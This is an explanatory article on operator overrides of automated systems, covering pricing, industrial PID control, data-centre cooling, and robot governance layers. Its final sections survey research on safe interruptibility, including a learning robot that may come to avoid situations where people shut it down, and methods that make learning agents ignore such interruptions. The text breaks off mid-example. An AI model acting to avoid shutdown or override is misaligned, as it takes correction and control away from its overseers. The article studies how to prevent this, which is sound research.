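# Operator override of AI decisions: replacing an action without editing the prediction or the policy

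## What is the difference between overriding an action and editing a prediction or a policy?

In an operator override, a person replaces an action that an automated system has chosen. For example, retailers that use software to set prices often let managers change them, pilots can take the controls back from an autopilot, and programmers can rewrite an AI agent's command before the agent runs it. Some systems let the operator change only the action. Others also let the operator change the forecast the system uses or the rule by which it decides. These changes are easy to confuse because each can lead to the same action on a given day, but they differ in how many decisions they affect and in the record they leave.

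### From prediction to executed action

In many automated systems, a model first predicts something, such as how many coats will sell at a certain price or how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A policy then turns the situation, and any predictions about it, into an action. The policy may be a rule that a programmer wrote, a routine that searches for the most profitable option, or a function learned from data. The action it chooses is the proposed action. The executed action is the one the system carries out, and it matches the proposed action unless the operator intervenes. The operator is the person who supervises the running system, as distinct from the engineers who build and retrain it.

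*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando sets prices. A model forecasts demand at 15 discount levels, an optimiser picks one, and managers may then overrule that choice.

In a situation *x*, the model *f* gives a prediction *p = f(x)*, and the policy *π* proposes an action *a = π(x, p)*. The executed action is *e = h(a, x)*, where *h* stands for whatever the operator does with the proposal. If the operator does nothing, *e = a*. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (Miroshnichenko, 2026) likewise uses separate symbols for the nightly price that the algorithm recommends and the property's actual price, and has the system record both.

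An operator can step in at three points:

- An **action override** replaces *a* in a particular case. The model and the policy stay as they were.
- A **prediction edit** replaces *p*, the number or category that the model predicted, before the policy uses it. The policy then runs as usual on the altered figure.
- A **policy edit** changes the rule, the parameters or the training that determine how the system acts in future cases. Retraining the model *f* belongs here too, because it alters every later prediction.

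A prediction or policy is read-only if the operator can see it but has no permission to change it.

Other fields use different terms for these concepts. In hotel pricing, *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024) distinguishes an "input override", which changes the demand assumptions or data behind the forecast, from an "output override", which changes the room rate that the system recommends. A table in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches the control engineering terms "control law" and "control input" to the machine-learning terms "policy" and "action". An input override in hotel pricing therefore changes what goes into the forecast, whereas a control input in engineering is the action itself.

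Some systems have no separate forecast. A spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, may compute a thrust command directly from the craft's measured position and speed. The operator then has no prediction to edit and can only replace the command or change the policy.

### Three ways to sell a coat for 80 euros

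Suppose a shop buys a coat for 50 euros and sells it for 100. The model forecasts weekly sales at three prices, and the policy proposes the price with the highest forecast profit.

| Price | Profit per coat | Forecast sales | Forecast profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros (full price) | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 80 euros (20% off) | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 60 euros (40% off) | 10 | 22 | 220 |

The policy proposes full price, but the operator has heard that a rival has cut its prices, and the model has no data on that. Relevant information that the operator has and the model lacks is called private information, and it is a common reason for letting people intervene. Gouttes (2024), in *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, lists a competitor's aggressive campaign among the events missing from a pricing tool's data.

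The operator expects to sell only 8 coats at full price, for a profit of 400 euros, and wants 20% off. If 16 coats sell at 80 euros, the discount earns 80 euros more than the operator expected from full price. If the model's forecast was right, the discount costs the shop 20 euros.

The simplest option is to replace this week's price of 100 euros with 80. The forecast of 10 sales at 100 euros does not change, and next week the policy will propose 100 again unless its inputs have changed. The override log records the proposed action, the executed action, who changed it, when and why. Its new entry lists 100 as the proposed price, 80 as the executed price and a rival's price cut as the reason, so anyone who reads it later can see that the operator and the model disagreed. The shop can compare the week's sales with the forecast of 16 at 80 euros, but it cannot check the forecast of 10 in the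 same way because no customer saw the coat at 100 euros that week.

Alternatively, the operator can change the forecast from 10 to 8. The policy then compares profits of 400, 480 and 220 and proposes 80 euros itself. The shop arrives at the same price, but the edit also affects any other decision that uses the forecast, such as how many coats to reorder. It may also change how the shop evaluates its prices, if that evaluation uses the same stored number. *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (2026), on retail discounting, notes that the forecasts used to evaluate a pricing experiment can also serve as the optimiser's input.

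Editing the forecast is also less certain to produce the price the operator wants. A rival's cheaper coats would presumably take some of the shop's sales at 80 euros too. If the operator lowers that forecast as well, from 16 to 14, profit at 20% off falls to 420 euros, which is still above 400, and the policy proposes the discount. If the operator lowers it to 13, profit is 390 euros and the policy stays at full price. Full price may be the better answer, and a complete edit can show the operator that the discount was a mistake, which typing in a price never will. But to make a complete edit, the operator has to consider every number the policy compares, whereas an action override requires only the price.

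The record also differs. If the log begins at the proposed action, it contains a proposal of 80, an execution of 80 and no override, so the disagreement is not recorded unless the system keeps both the model's original number and the edited one. Some forecasting software allows for this. SAS's *Override Calculator*, a tool for adjusting forecasts, distinguishes a "statistical forecast" from a "final forecast" that includes overrides and other constraints.

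The operator could also add a rule that takes 20% off all coats. This coat now costs 80 euros, and so does every other 100-euro coat in the shop, whether or not the rival sells anything like it. For a coat with the same forecast and no new competition, the rule gives up 20 euros a week by the model's figures, and it continues to do so after the rival's sale ends, until someone removes it. The weekly log will show nothing unusual, because the policy now outputs the discounted price. Any evidence of a human decision will be in the system's change history, if the shop keeps one, and that history will usually include the rule but not the individual prices it produced.

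Overriding the action is not always the best choice. If the rival's price cut lasts for months, an operator who types in 80 every Monday is doing by hand what a better forecast would do automatically. The override is the narrowest of the three interventions, and the only one that by its nature leaves the system's own proposal intact alongside the person's action.

### Approving, vetoing, stopping and changing the goal

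An operator overrides an action by supplying a different one. An operator who may only approve or refuse actions has less power. Under an approval requirement, the system waits for the operator's consent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents commonly work this way. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps through software tools. The agent shows an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out.

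With a veto, the system goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. An established scale of levels of automation puts approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this placement obscures a difference in kind. They call an approval requirement a gate, because nothing passes without the person, and a veto a switch, because the process runs without the person, who can still divert it.

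Neither power lets a manager set the coat's price at 80 euros. Refusing the 100-euro price doesn't set another one, so what customers pay depends on a fallback that someone had to design, perhaps last week's price. This matters little in a shop, but refusing a braking command in a moving car leaves it travelling at its present speed, so the refusal is itself a choice of action, and possibly a bad one.

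Stopping a system affects more than a veto does, because it halts the whole process rather than blocking one decision. A manager who switches off the pricing system to prevent one bad price also leaves every other coat without a new price. Baum and Laux's definition of corrective control covers interventions on both the output and the process, but an operator who can intervene only on the process is poorly equipped to handle a system that is right about most coats and wrong about one.

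All of these depend on timing. An operator who reads last week's log on Monday can influence next week's prices but not the ones customers have already paid. Baum and Laux set the cutoff at the moment a decision takes effect, however long that takes. A manager who reviews a batch of prices overnight, before the shop publishes them, can still override any of them.

Changing the system's goal is different, although it can also change the price of this coat. Suppose the shop sets the policy to maximise revenue instead of profit. The forecasts stay the same, revenue at the three prices comes to 1,000, 1,280 and 1,320 euros, and the policy proposes 40% off. A smaller change would produce the price the operator wanted. If the goal becomes profit plus a tenth of revenue, the three prices score 600, 608 and 352, and the policy proposes 80 euros. Limits remove options. If the shop forbids coat prices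 above 90 euros, the policy chooses the better of the two remaining prices, which is again 80 euros.

Changing a parameter or adding a limit edits the policy, because the change governs every later case, even if nobody has touched the optimiser's code. Gouttes describes managers who steer discounts through a single parameter, alpha, which trades immediate revenue against long-term profit. A small change to such a parameter can move thousands of prices. Her example of a limit is a ban on discounts above 10% for the best articles.

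The counterpart for AI agents is a standing rule, which someone sets in advance to allow or refuse every action of a given kind, such as deleting files, or to refer it to a person. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as human control, rather than ordinary design, when a person sets them for a system already in service, aims them at the setting where it runs and, most importantly, can inspect how it behaves there and revise the limits accordingly. A limit that no one can revisit during the system's life is part of its design.

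### Systems that act and systems that recommend

In the coat example, the price would have gone out at 100 euros if the operator had been away. Many systems that look similar instead issue a recommendation, a proposed action that takes effect only if a person adopts it.

Suppose the shop sells 1,000 different coats and its manager has time to review 100 of them each week. The manager agrees with the policy's price for 80 and picks another price for 20. If the system applies its prices by default, 980 coats carry the policy's price. If it only recommends prices, 80 coats do, and the 900 that the manager didn't review keep their old prices. A researcher would report that people departed from the algorithm in 2% of cases under the first arrangement and 92% under the second, even though the software, the manager and the manager's judgment are the same in both.

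Huelden and colleagues stress that the fashion retailer Zalando's algorithm sets prices by default, unlike the advisory tools in most earlier research. Zara gave its managers a tool that recommended prices, and according to the business school IESE, most were more likely to deviate from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Overload may well have the opposite effect in a system like Zalando's, because a manager who runs out of time leaves the algorithm's price in place.

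The baselines also differ. When a system acts by default, the natural way to test whether overrides add anything is to compare it with the same system running untouched. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) could make this comparison directly because its field experiment on an autonomous restocking system for vending machines assigned 553 workers to free overrides, limited overrides or none. Studies of recommendations more often compare people's decisions with and without advice. Managers who use a tool can do better than managers without it and still do worse than the tool would have done alone.

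Much of the best-known evidence on people and algorithms comes from courts and hospitals, where the software advises. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending and must still decide on parole or a sentence. The score is a prediction, and the software may not propose any action, so a judge who departs from the score is making the decision rather than undoing an earlier one. How often judges do so is good evidence of how much weight they give the score, but much weaker evidence of whether a supervisor would notice and correct a bad decision in a system that was already acting. Some findings probably carry over, such as those on whether experts hold useful private information, but each needs its own argument.

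The boundary can also shift in use. If a manager presses "accept all" every Monday without reading the list, the system now acts by default, even if it is documented as a recommending system.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on human control of machines often express this difference by placing a person in or on "the loop", the repeating cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. In the usual definitions, given by Hobbs and Li, a system with a human in the loop takes no action without that person's approval, while a system with a human on the loop acts independently as the person watches and gives guidance. They add a human out of the loop, who may give some instructions at the start and then leaves the system to itself. They consider approval suitable when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, and supervision suitable when people cannot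 decide fast enough.

Aviation researchers have an older pair of terms for much the same thing, management by consent and management by exception. The survey *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* asked 206 airline pilots which they preferred. They strongly favoured consent, mostly because it kept them in control, but leaned towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. These preferences do not establish which arrangement is safer. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods put air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through imagined incidents under management by exception, and found that early intervention was hard to justify and late intervention was hard to carry out.

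Baum and Laux replace the spatial picture with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. One person can be in both positions. In their example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. The car chooses its own route but the driver may overrule it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or overrule, so the driver can only influence it by adjusting the sensitivity beforehand.

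By this test, the coat manager who replaces 100 with 80 is on the loop if the price of 100 would otherwise have taken effect automatically, and in the loop if the system required a response first, even though the manager types the same thing in both cases.

Some people use these terms more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues say "human in the loop" covers people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace the term to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Someone in the loop may also fail to pay attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's distinction, argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

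*Humanwashing* (2026) is more dismissive, arguing that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop conveys little about who controls what. This criticism is justified when the aim is to tell overrides from edits, even against the causal version. Baum and Laux's test determines what happens if the person does nothing, but not what the person can change. A manager "on the loop" of the coat system might have only a box for entering this week's price, or full access to the forecast and policy behind that price.

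## How is an action override built so that the model stays unchanged?

The operator's command has to enter the software after the policy has chosen an action and before the system carries it out. Designers can arrange this by putting a small separate component between the policy and the machine or database it controls. The component receives the policy's proposed action and any command from the operator, picks one by a fixed rule and passes it on. It sends nothing back that could alter the model or the policy.

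### From proposal to execution

In the coat shop, the policy writes its proposed price to a table that the manager can read. The separate component then looks for a command about this coat in a second table, the only one the manager can write to. An arbitration rule determines which price applies. The component sends that price to the shop's tills and website, and logs both prices and the version of the model that made the forecast.

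```
p = f(x)                       # model, read-only
a = policy(x, p)               # proposed action; policy, read-only
c = operator_command(x)        # an action with an expiry time, or nothing

if c exists and has not expired:
    choice, source = c.action, "operator"
else if approval is required and has not arrived by the deadline:
    choice, source = fallback, "no approval"
else:
    choice, source = a, "policy"

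e = apply_hard_limits(choice)  # executed action
send(e)
log(time, x, versions, a, forecast_for(a), c, e, forecast_for(e), source)
```

The operator's command enters on the third line, after the model and the policy have finished. A refusal counts as missing approval, so it also leads to the fallback.

This arrangement works only if the policy has no other route to the machine. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a component for robots whose planning software may be a language model. The planner can only request a skill, such as grasping an object. A separate "governance layer" then allows, modifies or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. If people are in the room, for example, the layer might reduce the force and speed of a grasp without making the planner start again.

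The proof that no request can reach the robot without passing the layer's checks assumes that the hardware accepts commands from nowhere else. Engineers have to set up and maintain that restriction. In the coat shop, a nightly script that writes prices straight to the website would violate that assumption. Even when every request is checked, the layer can apply the wrong rules. Of 1,000 simulated robot requests, 507 were unauthorised, and 17 of those got through.

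The checks averaged about half a microsecond per action in the simulation. Qin and colleagues put the extra messaging on a real robot at 100 to 500 microseconds per call, compared with a typical control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds for a robot arm. They do not recommend the design for reflexes faster than a millisecond. It also fits poorly where a single neural network turns camera images directly into continuous movement, because such a robot never makes a discrete request that a person could replace. The component would instead have to limit speeds or the space the arm can reach.

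### What has to be read-only

The stored forecast and the input data need to be locked along with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the manager can overwrite the stored forecast of 10 coats before the policy reads it, the prediction can be edited even though the weights stay the same. A manager who can type in a different stock count can also change the forecast without directly editing the model or its output.

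A policy edit is easier to overlook when it is made in a configuration file and leaves the neural networks unchanged. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Each site has a configuration file that lists the sensors the controller reads, the settings it may change, its objective and its constraints. The team noticed that the older rule-based controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, so they edited the policy by relaxing those constraints.

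At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set 47°F to get 45°F. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer improves the data, but it also makes this learned correction wrong until the model has new data to train on. Technicians still need to be able to recalibrate it, so they need a maintenance permission separate from the operator's, and each recalibration needs a dated log entry.

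In software, the operator's account can be allowed to read proposals, forecasts and version numbers but to write only commands. The program that runs the model can load the weights from storage it cannot write to, while a separate account handles retraining and saves each new model under a new version number. Industrial control devices divide permissions in a similar way. NI's *Foundation Fieldbus Operational Modes* describes a mode setting with four fields: the requested mode, the actual mode, the permitted modes and the normal mode. The manufacturer defines the last two, so a user can request a mode but cannot add one to the permitted list.

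An override leaves a read-only policy unchanged, but the policy may still propose something different afterwards because its inputs have changed. If the shop sells more coats at 80 euros, next week's stock will be lower. BCOOLER mostly searches settings close to the previous ones, so after an override it would presumably start from the operator's value.

### Recomputing the forecast

If the manager cuts the price from 100 euros to 80 but the screen still shows the forecast for 100, a warehouse that uses that forecast will order 10 coats instead of the 16 needed at 80 euros. The shop could run out with six customers still to serve.

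The system should look up the forecast for the executed price and store it next to the original, each with its own price. Overwriting the 10 with 16 would fix the order, but the log would then wrongly show that the model had forecast 16 sales at 100 euros, and any later check of its accuracy would use a false number. Here the model has already produced the forecast for 80 euros. If the manager had chosen 85, the system would have to run the model again with that price as an input. Forecasts that don't depend on the action, such as tomorrow's outdoor temperature, need no update.

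BCOOLER's design makes this easy. Its networks take the current sensor readings and a candidate set of settings, and predict energy use and 24 other quantities that the building's managers want to keep within bounds. Every five minutes the software scores up to 100,000 candidates. Scoring the operator's settings as well would take almost no extra computation, and the software could then warn the operator if the model predicts that those settings would break a temperature limit.

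The new forecast may not be reliable, though. Luo and colleagues had mostly historical data from the rule-based controller, which seldom varied its settings, and their early models often predicted from the other readings alone. Such a model would give nearly the same forecast for the operator's choice as for the proposal. The team found the fault by changing one input at a time and comparing the model's response with known facts about the plant. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot.

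Overrides often put a system in conditions it has little data on, so the display should also show how uncertain the forecast is. BCOOLER trains ten networks and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Even a well-tested forecast does not account for the rival's sale, so the warehouse needs a separate field if it wants to record the manager's own estimate.

### The log entry

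A full entry for the coat might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Wool coat, Monday 09:00 |
| Versions | Model 12, policy 5, limits 3 |
| Inputs | Copy of the stock and sales data used |
| Proposed action and its forecast | 100 euros, 10 sales |
| Operator's command | 80 euros until Sunday night |
| Executed action and its forecast | 80 euros, 16 sales |
| Source of the executed action | Operator |
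| Who and why | Manager's name, rival's price cut |
| Outcome | Actual sales, added a week later |

The command and the executed action need separate fields because a limit may change the command before it is executed. If the shop forbids prices below the coat's cost of 50 euros and the manager types 45, the executed price is 50, which neither the policy nor the manager chose.

Version numbers matter most when the model changes often. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER every day, so reproducing an earlier forecast required knowing which model had made it. During the experiment, engineers also changed the software that turned BCOOLER's settings into equipment commands several times. A log that identified only the model would miss those changes. Qin and colleagues also record the rules in force, any alerts during execution, and the final outcome. They list debugging, audits, and learning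 by the agent among the uses of this record. Such learning could gradually change the model that the override was meant to leave unchanged.

### How long the override lasts

An override can cover one action, a set period or all actions until someone cancels it. The manager who expects the rival's sale to end on Sunday can give the 80-euro price the same end date. An override for one action is the least likely to remain after the reason for it has passed, but it suits slow decisions better than fast ones, since in BCOOLER's plants it would last only five minutes. An override that runs until someone cancels it saves the operator from repeating the command, but everyone may forget it is there.

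An override's effects can last longer than the command. To protect the chillers, BCOOLER's constraints stopped them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. If an operator's switching counts towards that limit, a brief override could restrict the policy for the rest of the two hours. When Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the rule-based controller on alternate days, they discarded the first two hours of data after each handover because the previous controller's effects carried over. An analyst judging overrides by their outcomes would need to allow for similar carryover.

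Factories have long used overrides that stay in force until someone ends them. Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which adjust something like a valve according to the gap between a measured value and a target, or setpoint. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. The most common variant of PID makes no prediction, so the operator has nothing to edit between the measurement and the action.

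Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* lists eight operating modes from an industrial standard for this type of device. In automatic mode, the controller calculates its output from a setpoint, which an operator may supply. In manual mode, the operator sets the output directly and the controller stops calculating it. In several other modes, the setpoint or the output comes from another device or program.

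An operator can therefore close a valve by switching to manual and setting the valve, which replaces an action, or by staying in automatic and lowering the setpoint, which changes the controller's goal. A setpoint can itself be an action at one layer and a goal at the layer below. Åström and Murray explain that advanced controllers often send setpoints to PID controllers below them. BCOOLER's water temperature of 45°F, for example, is an action for BCOOLER and a goal for the equipment that has to reach it.

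### Returning control without a jump

Switching from manual back to automatic can cause a sudden change, because the controller's calculation may no longer match the valve position the operator set. Engineers call switching without this jump "bumpless transfer".

The jump comes from the controller's memory. A PID controller adds up past errors, and this running total, the integral term, lets it remove a gap that a response to the present error alone would leave. Without the third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, the output is:

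*output = K × error + b*

Here *K* is a fixed gain and *b* is a bias that includes the accumulated total of past errors. Suppose a tank should be at 70°C but is at 65°C, so the error is 5. With *K* = 2 and *b* = 55, the controller would open the heating valve to 65%, but an operator has switched to manual and set it to 40%. If nothing adjusts *b*, the valve jumps from 40% to 65% when the operator returns control. The jump would be larger if the controller kept adding up errors during manual operation.

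The cure is to choose *b* so that the first automatic output equals the last manual one. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the formula:

*b = manual output − K × error*

In the example, *b* becomes 40 − 2 × 5 = 30, and the first automatic output is 10 + 30 = 40%. The valve stays where it was, and the integral term then opens it gradually because the tank is still too cold. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the company's controllers make this correction automatically by calculating the integral term that would have produced the manual output. MathWorks describes a similar method in which the controller runs in a "tracking mode" while a person has control.

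Engineers disagree about what should happen to the setpoint. McMillan's colleague Brian Hrankowsky estimated that in 99% of its uses in his plants, the term also meant that the setpoint moves to match the measured value. The tank's target would then become 65°C, and the valve would stay at 40% until the temperature drifted or someone entered a new target. In the other 1%, the target stays at 70°C and the controller starts adjusting the valve from its current position to reach it. McMillan, who was answering Hrankowsky, considers a smooth output essential in every case and the moving setpoint an option to choose according to the process and the operators' needs.

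Under the more common convention, an operator who takes over the valve for ten minutes hands it back with a different setpoint, which changes the controller's goal as a side effect. The Yokogawa manual allows either convention, but keeping the old setpoint is better if the override is supposed to leave the policy unchanged.

The correction to *b* is harmless in this respect, because it changes the controller's running memory but not its gain or target. But it does interfere with the log. While the controller tracks the operator's valve position, its calculated output equals the operator's by design, so that output can't serve as a record of what the controller would have done. A designer who wants both a smooth return and a record of disagreement has to save the controller's last independent proposal or run a second calculation for the log. The coat policy has no running total, so it can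 keep proposing 100 euros while the shop charges 80.

### Whether limits bind the operator

The pseudocode applies the hard limits to whichever action is selected, including the operator's. Similarly, in manual mode the operator sets the output, but Yokogawa notes that the device may still limit it.

Some safety systems can also take control away from a person. Hobbs and Li describe "run time assurance", in which a simple program with fully known workings monitors a more complex controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, and changes its output when safety requires it. On F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and it acts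 only after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

Hardly anyone would dispute the one limit that system enforces, but limits that engineers draw up for a complicated plant are more likely to be wrong. Before BCOOLER, building managers and engineers had never had to write out their constraints in full, and some of the first versions were so tight that the existing rule-based controller also violated them. If those limits had applied to the operators too, they would have prohibited some of the plant's ordinary operation.

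A designer can set two ranges, a narrow one for the policy and a wider one for people. `apply_hard_limits` must then also take the source of the action as an input. The wider range would exclude only actions that nobody should take, such as running a pump beyond its rated pressure.

### If the operator does not answer

A system that requires approval needs a fallback for when no one responds, just as it does for a refusal. It can keep the last action in force, carry out the proposed action anyway, stop, or hand over to a simpler controller. Stopping is often safe for a robot arm, but less safe if the arm is holding something heavy over a person.

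The approval component can also fail. Qin and colleagues chose a "fail-closed" default, which halts all actions if the governance layer crashes or stops responding. They acknowledge that halting could itself cause failures in time-critical work. Their design offers five levels of human authority, which reduces how often anyone has to respond. One level requires approval before an action, and another requires it only in high-risk situations. The other three let a person interrupt at any time, take direct control, or review the record afterwards.

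Cooling plants already have a complete rule-based controller, which is a better fallback than stopping. When BCOOLER's constraints conflicted and left it with no permissible action, that controller took over again and the building stayed cool.

### Leaving AI control in a data centre

Google's data centres used such a fallback on a larger scale. Google's system at first recommended cooling settings. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reported that managers decided whether to adopt each recommendation, and that the cooling systems used around 40% less energy as a result. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Google then let the system apply its settings directly.

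Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picked the combination that used the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sent those settings to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. Gamble and Gao also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings. They reported an average saving of about 30%.

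Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the local system then moved smoothly to the rules that had run the plant before. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the local system automatically switched to a neutral state. Neither switch required anyone to alter the networks.

Leaving AI control is a blunt override, like switching off the coat shop's whole pricing system. Gamble and Gao separately list a human override that supersedes any action by the AI, which suggests that operators could also intervene more narrowly. They don't explain how this override worked or how often anyone used it. The savings are the company's own figures, and they measure the effect of the controller, not the override.

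At the two sites where Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER, a rule-based controller was in charge by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but the building's system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch to accept them. The system returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, and either the development team or Trane could disable BCOOLER if they were uncomfortable with its settings. After a manual exit, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. This made it easier to turn BCOOLER off than to turn it back on, which is sensible when people already trust the fallback controller.

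The override on Google's data-centre controller works the same way whether the controller uses reinforcement learning or predictive control, because the switch acts on the controller's output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that no public primary source had confirmed that the controller uses reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the controller.

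### Testing the gate on a simulated robot

Qin and colleagues tested whether their governance layer would block actions that lacked a person's approval. In a simulated workspace shared with people, the robot's planner requested medium- and high-risk actions, sometimes with approval and sometimes without. The layer blocked 100% of the unapproved requests, but all of them went ahead when the approval gate was removed.

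The result is nearly guaranteed, since the software was instructed to block requests without approval, but it still needed checking because a gate that let those requests through would be useless. A broader test that included other kinds of forbidden action better shows how much the gate contributes. The full system intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 79.3% for the version without the human gate.

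Qin and colleagues use "human override" here to mean an approval requirement. Nobody supplied a different action, so the experiment did not test the branch of the arbitration rule in which an operator's command replaces the proposal. No people took part, and the software drew the approvals at random. The results therefore provide no evidence about human judgment, such as whether a supervisor would spot a dangerous request or approve it out of habit. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to a future study with real users.

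## Does the policy stay the same if the system learns from overridden cases?

The policy may change when the system is retrained, even if the operator can't edit it directly. The coat shop's manager can enter only a price. But if the shop retrains its model every month on the prices it charged and the coats it sold, the manager's 80 euros and that week's sales become training data, and the next model may differ because of them.

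Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that a trained policy stops adapting once its engineers freeze it, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. An override therefore doesn't change a frozen policy, but it can affect the next policy trained.

How overrides affect the policy depends on the learning method. Some methods reach the same policy they would have reached without overrides. Others learn to avoid situations where overrides happen, and some are designed to copy the operator.

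### Safe interruptibility

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, usually gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size. For each situation *s* and action *a*, many methods store a value *Q(s, a)*, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and continuing from there. The policy picks the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random tries.

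*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

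The remedy in "Safely Interruptible Agents" is to treat the shutdown as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy by another one. If the software treated it as part of the environment, like the rain, the robot would have good reason to avoid it. A learning method is "safely interruptible" if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, another standard method, lacks it but needs only a small correction.

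The proof requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation. An operator who always replaces the same action prevents that, so Orseau and Armstrong let each interruption take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as the system learns. Implemented literally, this would make a stop button sometimes do nothing, which few operators would accept on a real machine. The problem is smaller when the operator intervenes in only some cases, because the system can still try the action in the others.

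*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that learn together, where interruptions may change the joint policy.

### The Modified-Action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this work to almost any difference between the action a policy chooses and the action taken. They started from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation, a reward function and a discount factor. The model assumes that the system executes every action the policy *π* selects.

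Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one function:

*P_A(e | π, s)* = the probability that the executed action is *e*, given policy *π* and situation *s*

With no interference, the function's value is *π(e | s)*, the policy's own probability of choosing *e*. If an operator replaces half of all proposals with a fixed action *c*, the function gives half the probability to the policy's choices and half to *c*. Langlois and Everitt call *π* the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before allowing it to act. The function can also represent the effects of a worn motor or a damaged robot.

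They then examined three learning rules. After the system executes *e* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches situation *s′*, each rule makes the same kind of update:

*Q(s, e) ← Q(s, e) + α [r + γV − Q(s, e)]*

Here *α* is the learning rate, *γ* is the discount factor and *V* is the estimated value of the next situation. The rules differ only in *V*:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest value available in the next situation, *max Q(s′, a′)*.
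- **Virtual Sarsa** uses *Q(s′, a′)*, where *a′* is an action drawn from the policy, whether or not the system goes on to execute it.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses *Q(s′, e′)*, where *e′* is the action the system actually executes next.

Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa all credit the reward to the executed action, so a poor choice by the operator does not lower the value of the action it replaced. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa estimate future reward as if nobody will intervene, which is why both ignore overrides. Empirical Sarsa bases its estimate on what actually happens next, including the operator's replacements. Virtual Sarsa makes the same correction that Orseau and Armstrong had made to Sarsa.

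Ignoring overrides in this sense means that they don't affect what the system eventually learns, though they can still change its policy along the way. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values for a world without overrides, provided the system keeps trying every action in every situation. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop choosing actions at random.

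### Two routes with a discount of 0.9

Suppose a system chooses between two routes and earns nothing for the choice itself. At the end of route A, the policy proposes an action worth 10, but half the time the operator replaces it with one worth 2. At the end of route B, the policy proposes an action worth 7, and the operator never replaces it.

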